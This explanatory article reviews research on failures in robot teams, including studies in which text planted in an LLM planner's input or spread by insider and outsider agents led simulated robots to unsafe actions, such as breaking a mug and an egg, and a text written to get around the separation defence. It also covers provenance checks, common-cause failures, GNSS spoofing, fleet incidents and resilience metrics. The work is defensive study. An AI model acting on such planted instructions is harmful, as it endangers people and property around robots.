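| Task and design | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air and ground patrol (9 possible): plan, then dialogue | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Air and ground patrol: planner with feedback | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Item matching (12 possible): plan, then dialogue | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
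| Item matching: planner with feedback | 4.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the patrol, routing every report through the planner prevented most of the unsafe actions. In item matching, it helped GPT-4o but made little difference to the other two models.

The study also counted how many robots took up the false information, whether or not they acted on it. With Qwen3 and the planner with feedback, on average 7.6 of the nine patrol robots took it up, but the team committed only 0.6 unsafe actions. Based on messages alone, this team would have been rated almost completely compromised, but a test of actions alone would have missed how widely the claim had spread. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring messages and actions separately. Their new score for actions includes severity, unlike infectiousness, but it still gives extra weight to long chains and can exceed 1.

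Insiders usually did more damage because they did not have to persuade a robot first. In the same patrol with GPT-3.5-Turbo and a planner with feedback, an insider caused 4.6 of eight possible unsafe actions. In one exception, with GPT-4o and the plan-then-dialogue method, an outsider caused 6.2 of nine possible unsafe actions and an insider caused none.

Written safety instructions raised the average individual security score from 65.5 to 91.4, but they protected the teams unevenly. In the peer-dialogue patrol, Qwen3 scored 98.3 and GPT-4o scored 100 with these instructions, but the outsider still caused 5.6 of six possible unsafe actions with Qwen3 and 1.6 with GPT-4o.

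### One planner for the whole team

The follow-up left out fully central planning because robots in that design do not talk to one another. False information can still reach several of them, as Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) found in *When Prompts Control Robots*, a study of 252 runs with one to three robots in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o-mini planned the robots' actions. In the multi-robot runs, the robots had to put three foods in the fridge, and the researchers planted text in the planner's input that called for two unsafe actions, breaking a mug and an egg. In most of these runs, the text appeared only in one robot's observations.

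The planner read all the robots' observations together before it chose their actions, so text from one robot could affect what it told another to do. In a team of two, the second robot acted unsafely in all five runs, although its own observations contained nothing false. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the test later, this happened in three of five runs. Text from one robot affected only the robots that came after it in the planner's input, so they recommend putting robots that handle untrusted input last.

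The affected teammate was also more conspicuous than the robot with the planted text, averaging 2.0 unsafe actions in the first test compared with 0.6. As in the example of the hall, an operator who removed the more conspicuous robot would remove the wrong one.

In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with planted text (43.3%), the team achieved both its own task and the adversary's goal, an outcome called unsafe success. The rate was 12.5% in the first set of single-robot tests. The 43.3% combines six set-ups of five runs each, and the number of unsafe successes per set-up ranged from zero to four. It also seems to include runs in which the robots broke only one of the two objects. When the planted text appeared in the first robot's observations in a two-robot team, the researchers counted the adversary's goal as achieved in all five runs, although the team carried out only 80% of the unsafe actions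 on average.

Nagaraja and colleagues then had the planner call the model separately for each robot, giving it only that robot's observations. The teammate acted unsafely in none of five runs, compared with three of five in the repeated shared-call test. If separation had no effect, all three unsafe runs would fall among the shared-call runs one time in 12. Including the first five shared-call runs lowers this chance to about one in 140, so the effect is probably real. In five runs with a team of three, both teammates were also unaffected.

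Separation did not protect the robot whose own observations contained the planted text. The robots still shared a memory. When the researchers wrote a new text to get around the separation, it entered that memory in all five runs and led the teammate to act unsafely in one of them.

### Checking the origin and evidence of a claim

Separation offers only limited protection because a team has to share some information. Another defence is to check each claim before a robot or planner relies on it. In their August study, Huang and colleagues tested a program called the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate. It checks each message's source and supporting evidence, then labels the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check. The program does not block any messages. It passes verified ones unchanged and adds a warning to all the others that the claim does not prove,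 for example, that an area is clear or that someone has approved a handover.

If a patrol robot reported that the guard had taken over the north gate, its teammates would still read the report, but with a warning that it was unconfirmed. They could then ask the guard or keep their posts.

The researchers tested the program with Qwen3 on one task per design and ran each setting three times. The table shows the violation rate without and with the check.

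| Design and task | Outsider | Insider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | 93.3% → 44.4% | 100% → 55.6% |
| Plan, then dialogue, air and ground patrol | 87.5% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 54.2% |
| Planner with feedback, item matching | 33.3% → 11.1% | 38.9% → 16.7% |

The rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6% on average across the six settings. In three settings, violations fell even though the robots repeated the false claim more often than before. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robots mentioned the claim but marked it as unverified.

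More than a third of the opportunities for a violation still led to one, and the comparison does not show how much the warnings hindered the mission. In the warehouse patrol with an outsider, 103 of 131 messages carried a warning. If honest reports often carry warnings too, the robots may hold back when they should act, or the warnings may lose their effect.

The warning also has to stay in the message when a robot rewrites it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a framework for text-only agents that stores a claim's source, evidence and history separately from its wording. In the experiments, this helped later agents preserve the claim's meaning and history. The framework does not check whether the claim is true.

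Robots can sometimes check a report by inspecting the area it describes. Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a warehouse in which the central planner has already accepted a false report of obstacles. If every robot replans at once, the report can disrupt even robots whose routes do not pass through the reported area, because each detour takes up space that other robots had planned to use. In Bin Khalid and Min's method, a few robots inspect the area from a distance, robots whose routes lead through it may take a temporary detour, and the rest keep to their plans. They report that this limits the disruption, but they tested only false reports, so the results do not show how well the method would work when a report is true.

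Checking a teammate's report takes time away from the mission. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studied survey robots that could check a report by measuring the place again, and found that robots with language models did an unpredictable amount of checking. An operator might therefore do better to decide in advance which claims must be checked. For the patrol, these could include any claim that would leave a gate with fewer than two robots.

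### Judging the sender instead

A team can also try to identify and ignore unreliable members. In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) had software agents rate the credibility of one another's messages and drop the lowest-ranked senders. They report detecting close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds of debate. But the sender of a false claim may be an honest robot repeating a claim it received, so the team could again drop the wrong member.

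Recognising a bad teammate does not guarantee recovery. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooking game in which teams of four agents had to work while they talked. The teams eventually named nearly all the disruptive members, but they recovered only when an agent said in a single message who was responsible and what was going wrong. Instructing the agents to look for the culprit helped in the hardest case, but it reduced the performance of teams with no disruptive member by 37.5%. A robot patrol that is constantly suspicious could lose more from its caution than from an occasional false report.

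### Tests on real robots

All three studies of false information in robot teams took place in simulation. Huang and colleagues' first study describes an interface for physical robots, but its ethics statement confines the experiments to simulation, and their follow-up lists testing on real teams as future work. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

Real conditions could change the results in either direction. Radio delays and lost messages might interrupt the spread of a false claim, and a person might notice a robot leaving its post. But real sensors also produce errors when there is no attack, which could make false reports harder to recognise. The largest team in these studies had nine robots, so the results do not show whether a claim would die out or keep spreading among fifty.

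The models are also old, but the patrol results give little reason to assume that newer ones would check claims more carefully. Infectiousness was 0.69 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.62 with GPT-5.1. Huang and colleagues also found that long chains were more common with the more advanced models than with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes a related defence that was tested on physical robots. Each robot collects evidence about every incoming communication link and uses the link only once the evidence is strong enough. The method worked on two kinds of robot and against two kinds of attack, including in a network where malicious robots vastly outnumbered legitimate ones. It needs a detector that recognises compromised links more often than chance. A patrol robot that unknowingly repeats a false claim about the guard might not trigger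 such a detector, because neither the robot nor its link has been compromised.

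## Failures that hit all the robots at once

A false claim has to pass from robot to robot to reach all ten, so the team has some chance of stopping it along the way. It has no such chance in a common-cause failure, when something all the robots depend on fails, such as a central planner. The patrol's robots may also share a software version, a radio link and a guard who answers their calls. Outdoors, they would also share a position signal and the weather.

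Engineers cannot always tell from timing whether failures have a shared cause or spread from one robot to another. If a cleaner waxes the floor at the north gate, the robots skid one after another as they arrive, which looks like a failure spreading between them. An engineer can check by rerunning the night in a simulator with one robot at a time. If each robot still skids, the cause is shared. In the earlier example of the hall, C would have passed the pillar safely if it had been alone, so that crash was a case of propagation.

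Failures that spread from robot to robot need different repairs from failures that hit all the robots at once. Disconnecting the first robot to fail can stop a failure from spreading, but it does not help nine others that are about to install the same faulty update.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have used the beta-factor model since the 1970s, at first mainly for safety equipment in nuclear power stations. The model assumes that a share β (beta) of a robot's probability of failure, p, comes from causes that disable every robot at once. The probability of a shared failure is therefore βp, and the remaining (1 − β)p is the probability of a failure that affects one robot alone.

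Suppose that each of ten robots fails during the night with probability 0.05, and that the mission ends if six or more fail. If all the failures are independent, the k-out-of-N calculation gives

Σ C(10, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(10−i), for i from 6 to 10 ≈ 0.0000028

or about three in a million. Now suppose that one tenth of the failures are shared, so β = 0.1. The shared cause has a probability of 0.005, and each robot's individual failure has a probability of 0.045. The mission ends if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur but six or more robots fail individually:

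0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0000015 ≈ 0.005

The risk is now five in a thousand, about 1,800 times as high, although each robot is as reliable as before.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of robots, so a team of twenty would face the same 0.005. Protecting each robot better against individual faults would hardly reduce the risk either. Even if only one failure in a thousand were shared, the mission would be about 19 times as likely to end as it would be if all failures were independent. The result therefore depends mostly on β, which is hard to estimate because few operators have seen enough shared failures.

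### When an adversary chooses the shared cause

In the model, shared failures happen by chance, with a probability estimated from past accidents. If an adversary can disturb the radio link, the risk also depends on how often the adversary tries and how often an attempt works. For example, if there is an attempt on one night in fifty and a quarter of attempts succeed, this adds another 0.005 and doubles the patrol's risk. Neither the attempt rate nor the success rate can be found in a record of accidents.

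An average over all nights also doesn't account for the adversary's ability to choose the night. In this example, the average risk is about one in a hundred, but the risk on the night of an attempt is one in four, and the adversary may choose the night when the warehouse holds its most valuable goods.

A low β can also be misleading. An operator who buys a radio that rarely breaks down reduces the share of accidental failures that hit the whole team, but an attacker may be able to disrupt the new radio just as easily as the old one.

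The simple model also assumes that a shared cause disables every robot, but a real cause may disable only some. More detailed versions give separate probabilities to causes that disable two robots, three robots and so on. These versions still describe only accidents, and they don't account for robots that fail because others have failed.

### A whole team in the wrong place

Satellite navigation is one of the most important things that outdoor robots share. In *Breaking the Formation*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas considered it reasonable to assume that false satellite signals would affect only part of a drone swarm, because a swarm can spread over a wide area. They simulated drones that divided a region into equal parts, so one drone's false position also changed where its neighbours flew. In some starting arrangements, the drones flew about five times as far as normal. An operator could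 notice this propagation from the extra flying or gaps in coverage.

Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS-WASP*, showed that false signals can displace all the receivers in an area together while almost preserving the distances between them. GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system. If robots i and j are really at positions x_i and x_j, and both compute positions that are wrong by the same displacement d, then

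(x_i + d) − (x_j + d) = x_i − x_j

If both positions are displaced equally, the displacement cancels out and comparing them does not expose the attack. In practice the two displacements differ slightly. In a test with two real receivers about 10 metres apart, the distance between their computed positions was wrong by 0.97 metres on average, even at locations 1,000 metres from the attack's reference position.

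In the hall, robot B's camera could have revealed a 4-metre error in A's report. After a displacement of this kind, the same check would typically find a mismatch of about a metre, which is easy to mistake for normal satellite navigation error. In simulations, four receivers arranged in a square did not detect the false signals anywhere in an area of one square kilometre.

Comparing the satellite position with a robot's motion sensors may not help either, because when the robot moves 5 metres north, its false position also moves about 5 metres north. Tibaldo and colleagues found that widely spaced receivers can detect the small remaining errors by collecting measurements over time, but this makes the system more complex and delays the alarm. A robot might do better with a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises the gate.

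### Five fleets that failed together

The table lists five recent failures of real fleets. None is known to have been an attack, but only the first has a final official report.

| Incident | Shared cause | Vehicles affected | Harm | Accidental or hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone show, Docklands, Melbourne, July 2023 | Wind above the drones' limit | 427 of 500 lost | No injuries | Accidental |
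| Drone show, Orlando, December 2024 | Errors in preparing the show, including a flight-path file that was not sent | About 48 of 500 | One child seriously injured | Accidental, on preliminary findings |
| Waymo robotaxis, San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut and overloaded remote assistance | 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars | Ambulance delayed by 40 minutes | Accidental |
| Apollo Go robotaxis, Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspected system failure | At least 100 | No injuries, according to police | No attack reported, but cause not explained |
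| Drone show, Sydney, May 2026 | Radio problem, according to the operator | 89 of 1,000 | No injuries | Probably accidental, according to the operator; investigation open |

**Docklands.** According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the Melbourne show, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), the drones' wind limit was 8 metres a second, but the wind reached 18.5 as they flew out over the harbour. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on each being in the right place at the right time. The wind was a shared cause that pushed them out of position, and the failure then spread from drone to drone as some dropped from the upper layers into the lower ones and collided.

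Two safeguards also failed in the same wind. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but the motors could not both resist the wind and keep the drones in the air, so most of them came down in the water. The public was 47 to 54 metres from the show, a distance based on the wind limit. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres. At least 11 drones crossed the electronic boundary around the show.

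Neither pilot knew that the control computer displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no warning when the wind exceeded the limit. The investigators also considered an attack, but they ruled out interference with the satellite signals and found no commands from an outsider. The drones had also reported themselves out of position, which the investigators said hijacked drones sent to new positions would probably not have done. By the same reasoning, a swarm displaced by false satellite signals might report no errors.

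**Orlando.** The wind was light at the Florida show, but the crew made errors in preparation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* that they had not sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, and some collided as they moved into their first pattern. One hit a child in the face and chest. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that he was seven and needed surgery.

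The whole show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put its boundary too close to the audience. At 100 metres from the centre of rotation, that moves a drone about 12 metres sideways. Rotation doesn't change the distances between drones, so the drones could not have found the error by comparing positions, and someone had to check the show against the ground. The operator has since proposed that a second person confirm each step before launch.

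A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars waited at junctions. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

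Remote assistants who can easily handle independent problems can be overwhelmed when every car has the same problem at once. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. The rates in the following example are invented. If all 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, about 13 arrive a minute and the assistants are mostly idle. If a blackout makes each car send one every five minutes, 160 arrive a minute and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

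ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each of the nearly 1,600 stoppages lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stoppages, since some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA also says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

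Some of the stopped cars also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, has proposed that the state require emergency plans from robotaxi companies. Larger fleets would have stricter duties because the risk to the whole system grows with the number of vehicles.

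Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars were affected, according to a traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure", a term that does not identify what broke, while they were still investigating the cause.

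Stopping in the road was unsafe. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars. *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (CarExpert, 2026) cites a report that linked at least three road accidents to the outage. The article adds that the authorities stopped issuing new licences and barred all robotaxi operators, not only Apollo Go, from expanding their fleets until the analysis was complete.

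Skymagic, which operated the Sydney drone show, blamed a change in radio frequency during take-off. According to the company's statement in Clarke (2026), *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, some drones then made emergency landings because their positions were no longer accurate enough. *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove) reports that six came down on boardwalks and a bridge.

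Ordering the swarm to hold its position seems to have worked, unlike at Docklands. Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* quotes Skymagic as saying the drones stopped in the air and the unaffected ones then flew home. The company also said it believed there was no foul play but was still investigating. ATSB (2026) lists the accident under data-link problems and expects to publish its report in the last quarter of 2026.

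These five cases show that one disturbance can stop hundreds of vehicles within minutes. We cannot infer from them how often adversaries attack fleets, since an operator might mistake an attack for a fault or keep it secret.

### A shared flaw that could spread

Identical robots can also share a weakness that helps a failure spread. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up function of several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. They said an attacker could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then take over others within radio range. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

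This combines the two kinds of failure. All the robots have the flaw because they run the same software, but each becomes compromised only when another reaches it. Keeping robots out of one another's radio range might therefore slow the spread, though it would not slow a faulty update from the manufacturer. No public report seems to show that anyone had used the flaw against a fleet by early October 2026, so the spread from robot to robot remains at most a demonstrated risk.

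### Using different sensors and software

The usual remedy for common-cause failure is diversity, which means giving robots different parts or programs so that one cause does not disable them all. Suppose each version of the patrol's software has its own flaw, which disables all the robots running that version with probability 0.005. The flaws are independent of one another, and each robot still fails on its own with probability 0.045.

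| Versions | Robots running each version | Probability that the mission ends | Probability that at least one version fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 3 | 0.24 in 1,000 | 15 in 1,000 |

A second version gives only limited protection. If one version fails, five robots are left, and one more breakdown ends the mission. With three versions, a single flaw disables at most four robots, and the team still has some to spare.

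The last column shows that each added version makes it more likely that some robots will fail. Diversity is still worthwhile if the mission can survive the loss of a few robots, but not if the flaw makes a robot drive into people, because one such robot is enough to break the safety limit.

The calculation also assumes that different versions fail independently, which may be too optimistic. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different programmers had written to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Different programmers can misread a difficult passage in the same way, and adding more versions does not correct a mistake in the specification itself.

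Testing also takes more work. With three versions, a team can have any of seven combinations, counting those with only one or two versions. An engineer who tests each version separately might miss a collision between robots with different rules for giving way.

The operator also has to decide where each version goes. If the five robots at the north gate run one version and the five at the south gate run another, a flaw in either can leave a gate empty. The operator could put both versions at each gate, but would then have to preserve the mix whenever robots swap posts or leave to charge.

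Using different sensors creates a similar coordination problem. If a robot's camera and satellite receiver give different positions, a third sensor can help determine which is right only if it shares no weakness with either. Three satellite receivers would give matching positions that could all be wrong. Two robots with different sensors may also place their meeting point a metre apart, which matters if one has to hand a crate to the other.

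Sometimes a separate source of information is enough, without changing the whole fleet. At Docklands, the operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single weather drone before the show. ATSB considers it highly likely that this drone would have met the same wind and revealed that the show should not go ahead. A different position sensor would not have helped, because it would not have given the motors more power. The operator now makes a test flight with a weather drone before each launch.

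Installing updates in stages is another inexpensive form of diversity. If the operator updates two robots at each gate and waits a week before updating the other six, a faulty update disables at most four. However, a security fix also reaches those six robots a week late, which could matter for a flaw like the one in the Unitree robots.

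## Measuring how much of the mission was lost

If a faulty update disables four of the patrol's ten robots, the operator will want to know how much of the mission was lost to the fault. This requires comparing the team's output with that of healthy teams. Suppose that twenty warehouse robots, ten of them faulty, deliver 12 items in a test. An engineer would need to repeat the test with twenty healthy robots to find how many items the team should have delivered. Repeating it with ten healthy robots would show how many items the team would have delivered if the faulty robots had been absent.

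The second baseline matters because a failed robot can do more damage by staying than by leaving, as happens in anchoring. Without this baseline, the engineer can't tell whether the team has too few working robots, in which case spares would help, or whether the faulty robots are getting in the way and have to be removed.

### Robustness and fault tolerance

In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert derive one indicator from each baseline. Suppose m robots fail in a team of N. Let P_o be the output of the full healthy team, P_F the output with the m faulty robots still in place, and P_S the output of a healthy team of N − m.

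If every robot contributes equally, m faulty robots should cost the team m/N of its output. The team is robust if it does better than that:

P_F > P_o − (m/N) × P_o

Dividing by P_o and moving everything to one side gives the robustness indicator:

R = (P_F − P_o)/P_o + m/N

This R is unrelated to the robustness score in temporal logic.

The fault-tolerance indicator is the change in output with m faulty robots minus the change with m robots removed:

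FT = (P_F − P_o)/P_o − (P_S − P_o)/P_o = (P_F − P_S)/P_o

In their simulated warehouse, 20 healthy robots delivered 29 items in 500 seconds and 10 delivered 18. Together with the invented figure of 12 items for the half-faulty team, this gives:

- R = (12 − 29)/29 + 10/20 = −58.6% + 50% = −8.6 percentage points
- FT = (12 − 18)/29 = −20.7 percentage points

A positive R means the team lost a smaller share of its output than of its robots, which is graceful degradation. Here R is negative, because the team lost half its robots and almost 59% of its output. A positive FT means the faulty robots are still useful, perhaps because they can relay messages even though they can no longer carry anything. A negative FT means the team would do better without them. In the example, removing the ten faulty robots from the building would raise deliveries from 12 to 18.

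R and FT can have different signs. If the half-faulty team had delivered 16 items, R would be +5.2 and FT −6.9, so the team would count as robust even though it would have delivered two more items without its faulty robots. Half of a healthy team delivers more than half as much as the whole, probably because it is less crowded, and this adds 12.1 points to R in this example, whatever the faulty robots do.

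In a very crowded team the effect is larger. In this simulation, 150 healthy robots delivered fewer items (69) than 100 did (74). If 50 of the 150 were faulty and the team delivered only 47 items, R would still be slightly positive, and an engineer who reported only R would miss that removing the faulty robots would raise the total to 74.

### Four faults in a simulated warehouse

Milner and colleagues applied both indicators to a team of 25 robots in a square arena 10 metres wide. The robots had no map. They searched at random for requested items and found the delivery area by following signals from teammates that had recently been there. The team had to deliver the items in the order users had requested them.

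The researchers tested four faults separately. A faulty robot always signalled that it was in the delivery area, could not pick up items, could not communicate, or could not deliver what it was carrying. The table shows how many items the team delivered in 500 seconds.

| Faulty robots | Team without them | False signal | Cannot pick up | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
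| 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

By these figures, the team was robust to three failures of any of the first three kinds, but to only one robot that could not deliver. A test with a single faulty robot would therefore have shown no loss. With two robots that could not deliver, R falls to −53.5 points and FT to −51.3. If such a robot picks up the next item on the list, every later delivery has to wait, which is why 8% of the robots reduced the team's output by 62%.

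The other differences are too small to draw much from. Three robots with a false signal give an FT of −2.6 points, which counts as intolerance of that fault, but the difference is only one delivered item. Chance may explain it, since 22 healthy robots delivered one item more than 23. In the separate test of team sizes, 30 robots delivered only 33 items, six fewer than the 25 robots here, so either the set-ups differed or the results vary considerably from run to run. The published figures include no measure of that variation.

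The false signal also did surprisingly little damage, given that it misleads teammates. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the faulty robots otherwise behaved normally and nobody chose where they signalled from.

### Depth, recovery and area

Both indicators use only the final total. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out performance over time, including how long a team takes to get away from a failed robot. For that, an engineer needs a performance curve, which plots what the team is achieving at each moment. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines the relation between the curve and the total. If F(t) is the team's performance at time t, what it has accomplished since the start is the area under the curve:

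A(t) = ∫ F(τ) dτ, from the start of the mission to t

For delivery robots, F might be items delivered per minute and A the number delivered so far. The baseline is a second curve from an undisturbed mission. A flat line at 100% is often good enough, but not if normal performance varies, as it does when patrol robots leave to charge. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) similarly compares a swarm's curve with the one it would produce under ideal conditions. A third curve, from a team of only the healthy robots, would show when the faulty robots were making performance worse than if they were absent.

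An engineer can read several measures from these curves:

- **Depth of loss** is the largest gap between the disturbed curve and the baseline.
- **Time to recover** runs from the start of the loss until performance is back at a stated level.
- **Level regained** is the performance at which the team settles afterwards.
- **Share of the mission kept** is the area under the disturbed curve divided by the area under the baseline.

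The level of performance a team regains needs its own figure, separate from recovery time, because many teams recover only partly. *QED* (2020), a study of robot swarms that switch to a different behaviour after a fault, found that faults typically cut performance by 23% to 25%, and that the loss was still 8% to 12% after recovery. If "recovered" meant a return to 100%, such a swarm would never count as recovered, even if it quickly regained most of its performance. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which concerns AI systems that manage congestion in power grids, likewise reports the lowest and highest reward after a disturbance and the time taken to reach each.

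Recovery during the mission also differs from repair afterwards. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) rates attacks on drones separately for mission disruption and for irrecoverability. After an attack ends a flight, the drone may need only a software patch, or it may need new hardware.

All these measures depend on when the engineer decides the loss begins and ends. Suppose a team's output over eight minutes, as a percentage of normal, is 100, 96, 70, 60, 80, 93, 97 and 100. The loss lasted six minutes if anything under 98% counts, but three if only values under 90% count. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, object that boundaries drawn by hand make the results depend on the analyst. They trained programs to draw the boundaries, using simulated wireless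 networks in which some transmitters had failed. On other networks of this kind, the best programs estimated the overall measures of resilience with an average error below 1%. On a simulated airport in bad weather, which they had not been trained on, the average error was between 1.7% and 9.6%. Nobody has shown that the programs work for robot teams, where it is simpler to write down a threshold before the test.

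### Equal areas with different consequences

The area is popular because it combines the depth and duration of a loss in one number, but very different losses can produce the same number. Suppose the patrol has to fill four posts for an hour, two at each gate, and its performance is the percentage of posts filled. The table shows two invented nights.

| Minutes | 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–50 | 50–60 | Share of the mission kept |
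| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First night | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Second night | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |

One of the four posts is empty for 40 minutes on the first night, and all four are empty for ten minutes on the second. The area lost is the same, because 25% × 40 = 100% × 10, but the two nights differ clearly in the depth and duration of the loss. A thief would much prefer the second night, when nobody is watching either gate. But if a fire breaks out, the first night may be worse, because one exit is a robot short for 40 minutes.

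Strzoda and colleagues note that the longest or deepest stage of a disruption dominates the area. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) calls the ratio of areas reasonable but simple, and cautions that it reveals little about the process behind the loss. The area also depends on the attack as well as on the team, as *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) notes. A team that kept 90% of its mission when one robot sent false positions is not necessarily more resilient than a team that kept 80% when three did. The comparison is fair only if both teams faced the same disturbance.

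*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) divides the result by the mission time so that missions of different lengths can be compared. This works as long as the engineer uses the planned time. If an attack ends a one-hour patrol after ten perfect minutes, dividing by ten minutes gives 100%, whereas dividing by the planned hour gives 17%.

The same study combines the scores for several objectives into one by taking their root mean square (the square root of the average of their squares). For a patrol, this can hide a complete failure on one objective. With equal weights, a team that watches the north gate all night and never the south gate scores √((1² + 0²)/2) = 0.71, slightly more than the 0.70 for a team that watches each gate for 70% of the night. If the mission requires watching both gates, each gate needs a separate score.

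### Forecasting whether a drone mission can go on

An operator may need an estimate of the loss while the attack is still under way. CONCORDIA's *Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions* describes a method for estimating it that researchers at Imperial College London and Airbus developed within a European cybersecurity project. They use the example of a team of drones surveying a wildfire, and measure the mission by the area covered over time.

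*Analyzing the viability of UAV missions facing cyber attacks* (Soikkeli, Perner and Lupu, 2021) models missions with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as the things they represent change state. In the model, an attack spreads from drone to drone, depending on which drones communicate. The operator can contain the attack by cutting links or withdrawing compromised drones, or can send replacements. Repair is rarely practical because a flight lasts only as long as the battery.

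An invented example shows why the researchers distrust intuition about how much of a mission was lost. Ten drones each survey one square of land a minute for 30 minutes, so without an attack the team covers 300 squares. The firefighters need at least 240. An attack stops one drone in the tenth minute and another every two minutes after that.

| Operator's response | Drones lost | Squares covered | Enough for the mission? |
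| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the attack at minute 14 | 3 | 246 | Yes |
| Contains it at minute 18 | 5 | 220 | No |
| Contains it at minute 18 and adds two drones at minute 20 | 5 | 240 | Just |

A delay of four minutes turns a success into a failure, and two replacement drones make up for the delay only if they arrive by minute 20. An operator can also use such a forecast to judge when the mission is no longer worth continuing. The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed speed of the attack, though, which the operator is unlikely to know in advance.

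Soikkeli's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Improving resilience to cyber-attacks by analysing system output impacts and costs*, extended the approach to other systems. In one case study, choosing countermeasures by their effect on output over the whole attack led to more cost-effective responses than ignoring that effect.

### Win rates in the Wolfpack study

Many measurements of how attacks affect teams come from cooperative reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error to increase a shared reward. Researchers often test such teams in battles from the computer game StarCraft II, where the simplest measure of mission success is the share of battles won.

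Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attack that disturbs one agent and then the teammates that respond to help it. Earlier attacks usually disturbed one agent at a time. The researchers also trained a team to withstand the new attack. They measured win rates on six maps, with five random seeds (starting values that make each training run different). The table shows average win rates over the six maps.

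| Disturbance | Standard training | Training against the Wolfpack attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 78.6% | 95.9% |
| Earlier attack on one agent at a time | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Wolfpack | 39.4% | 93.4% |

The standard team lost about 20 percentage points under random disturbance and about 59 under the Wolfpack attack. Some of this difference could come from the number of agents disturbed. But on two of the maps, the researchers also tested a version of the attack that chose the responding agents and the timing at random. It did less damage, so the choice of targets and timing mattered too.

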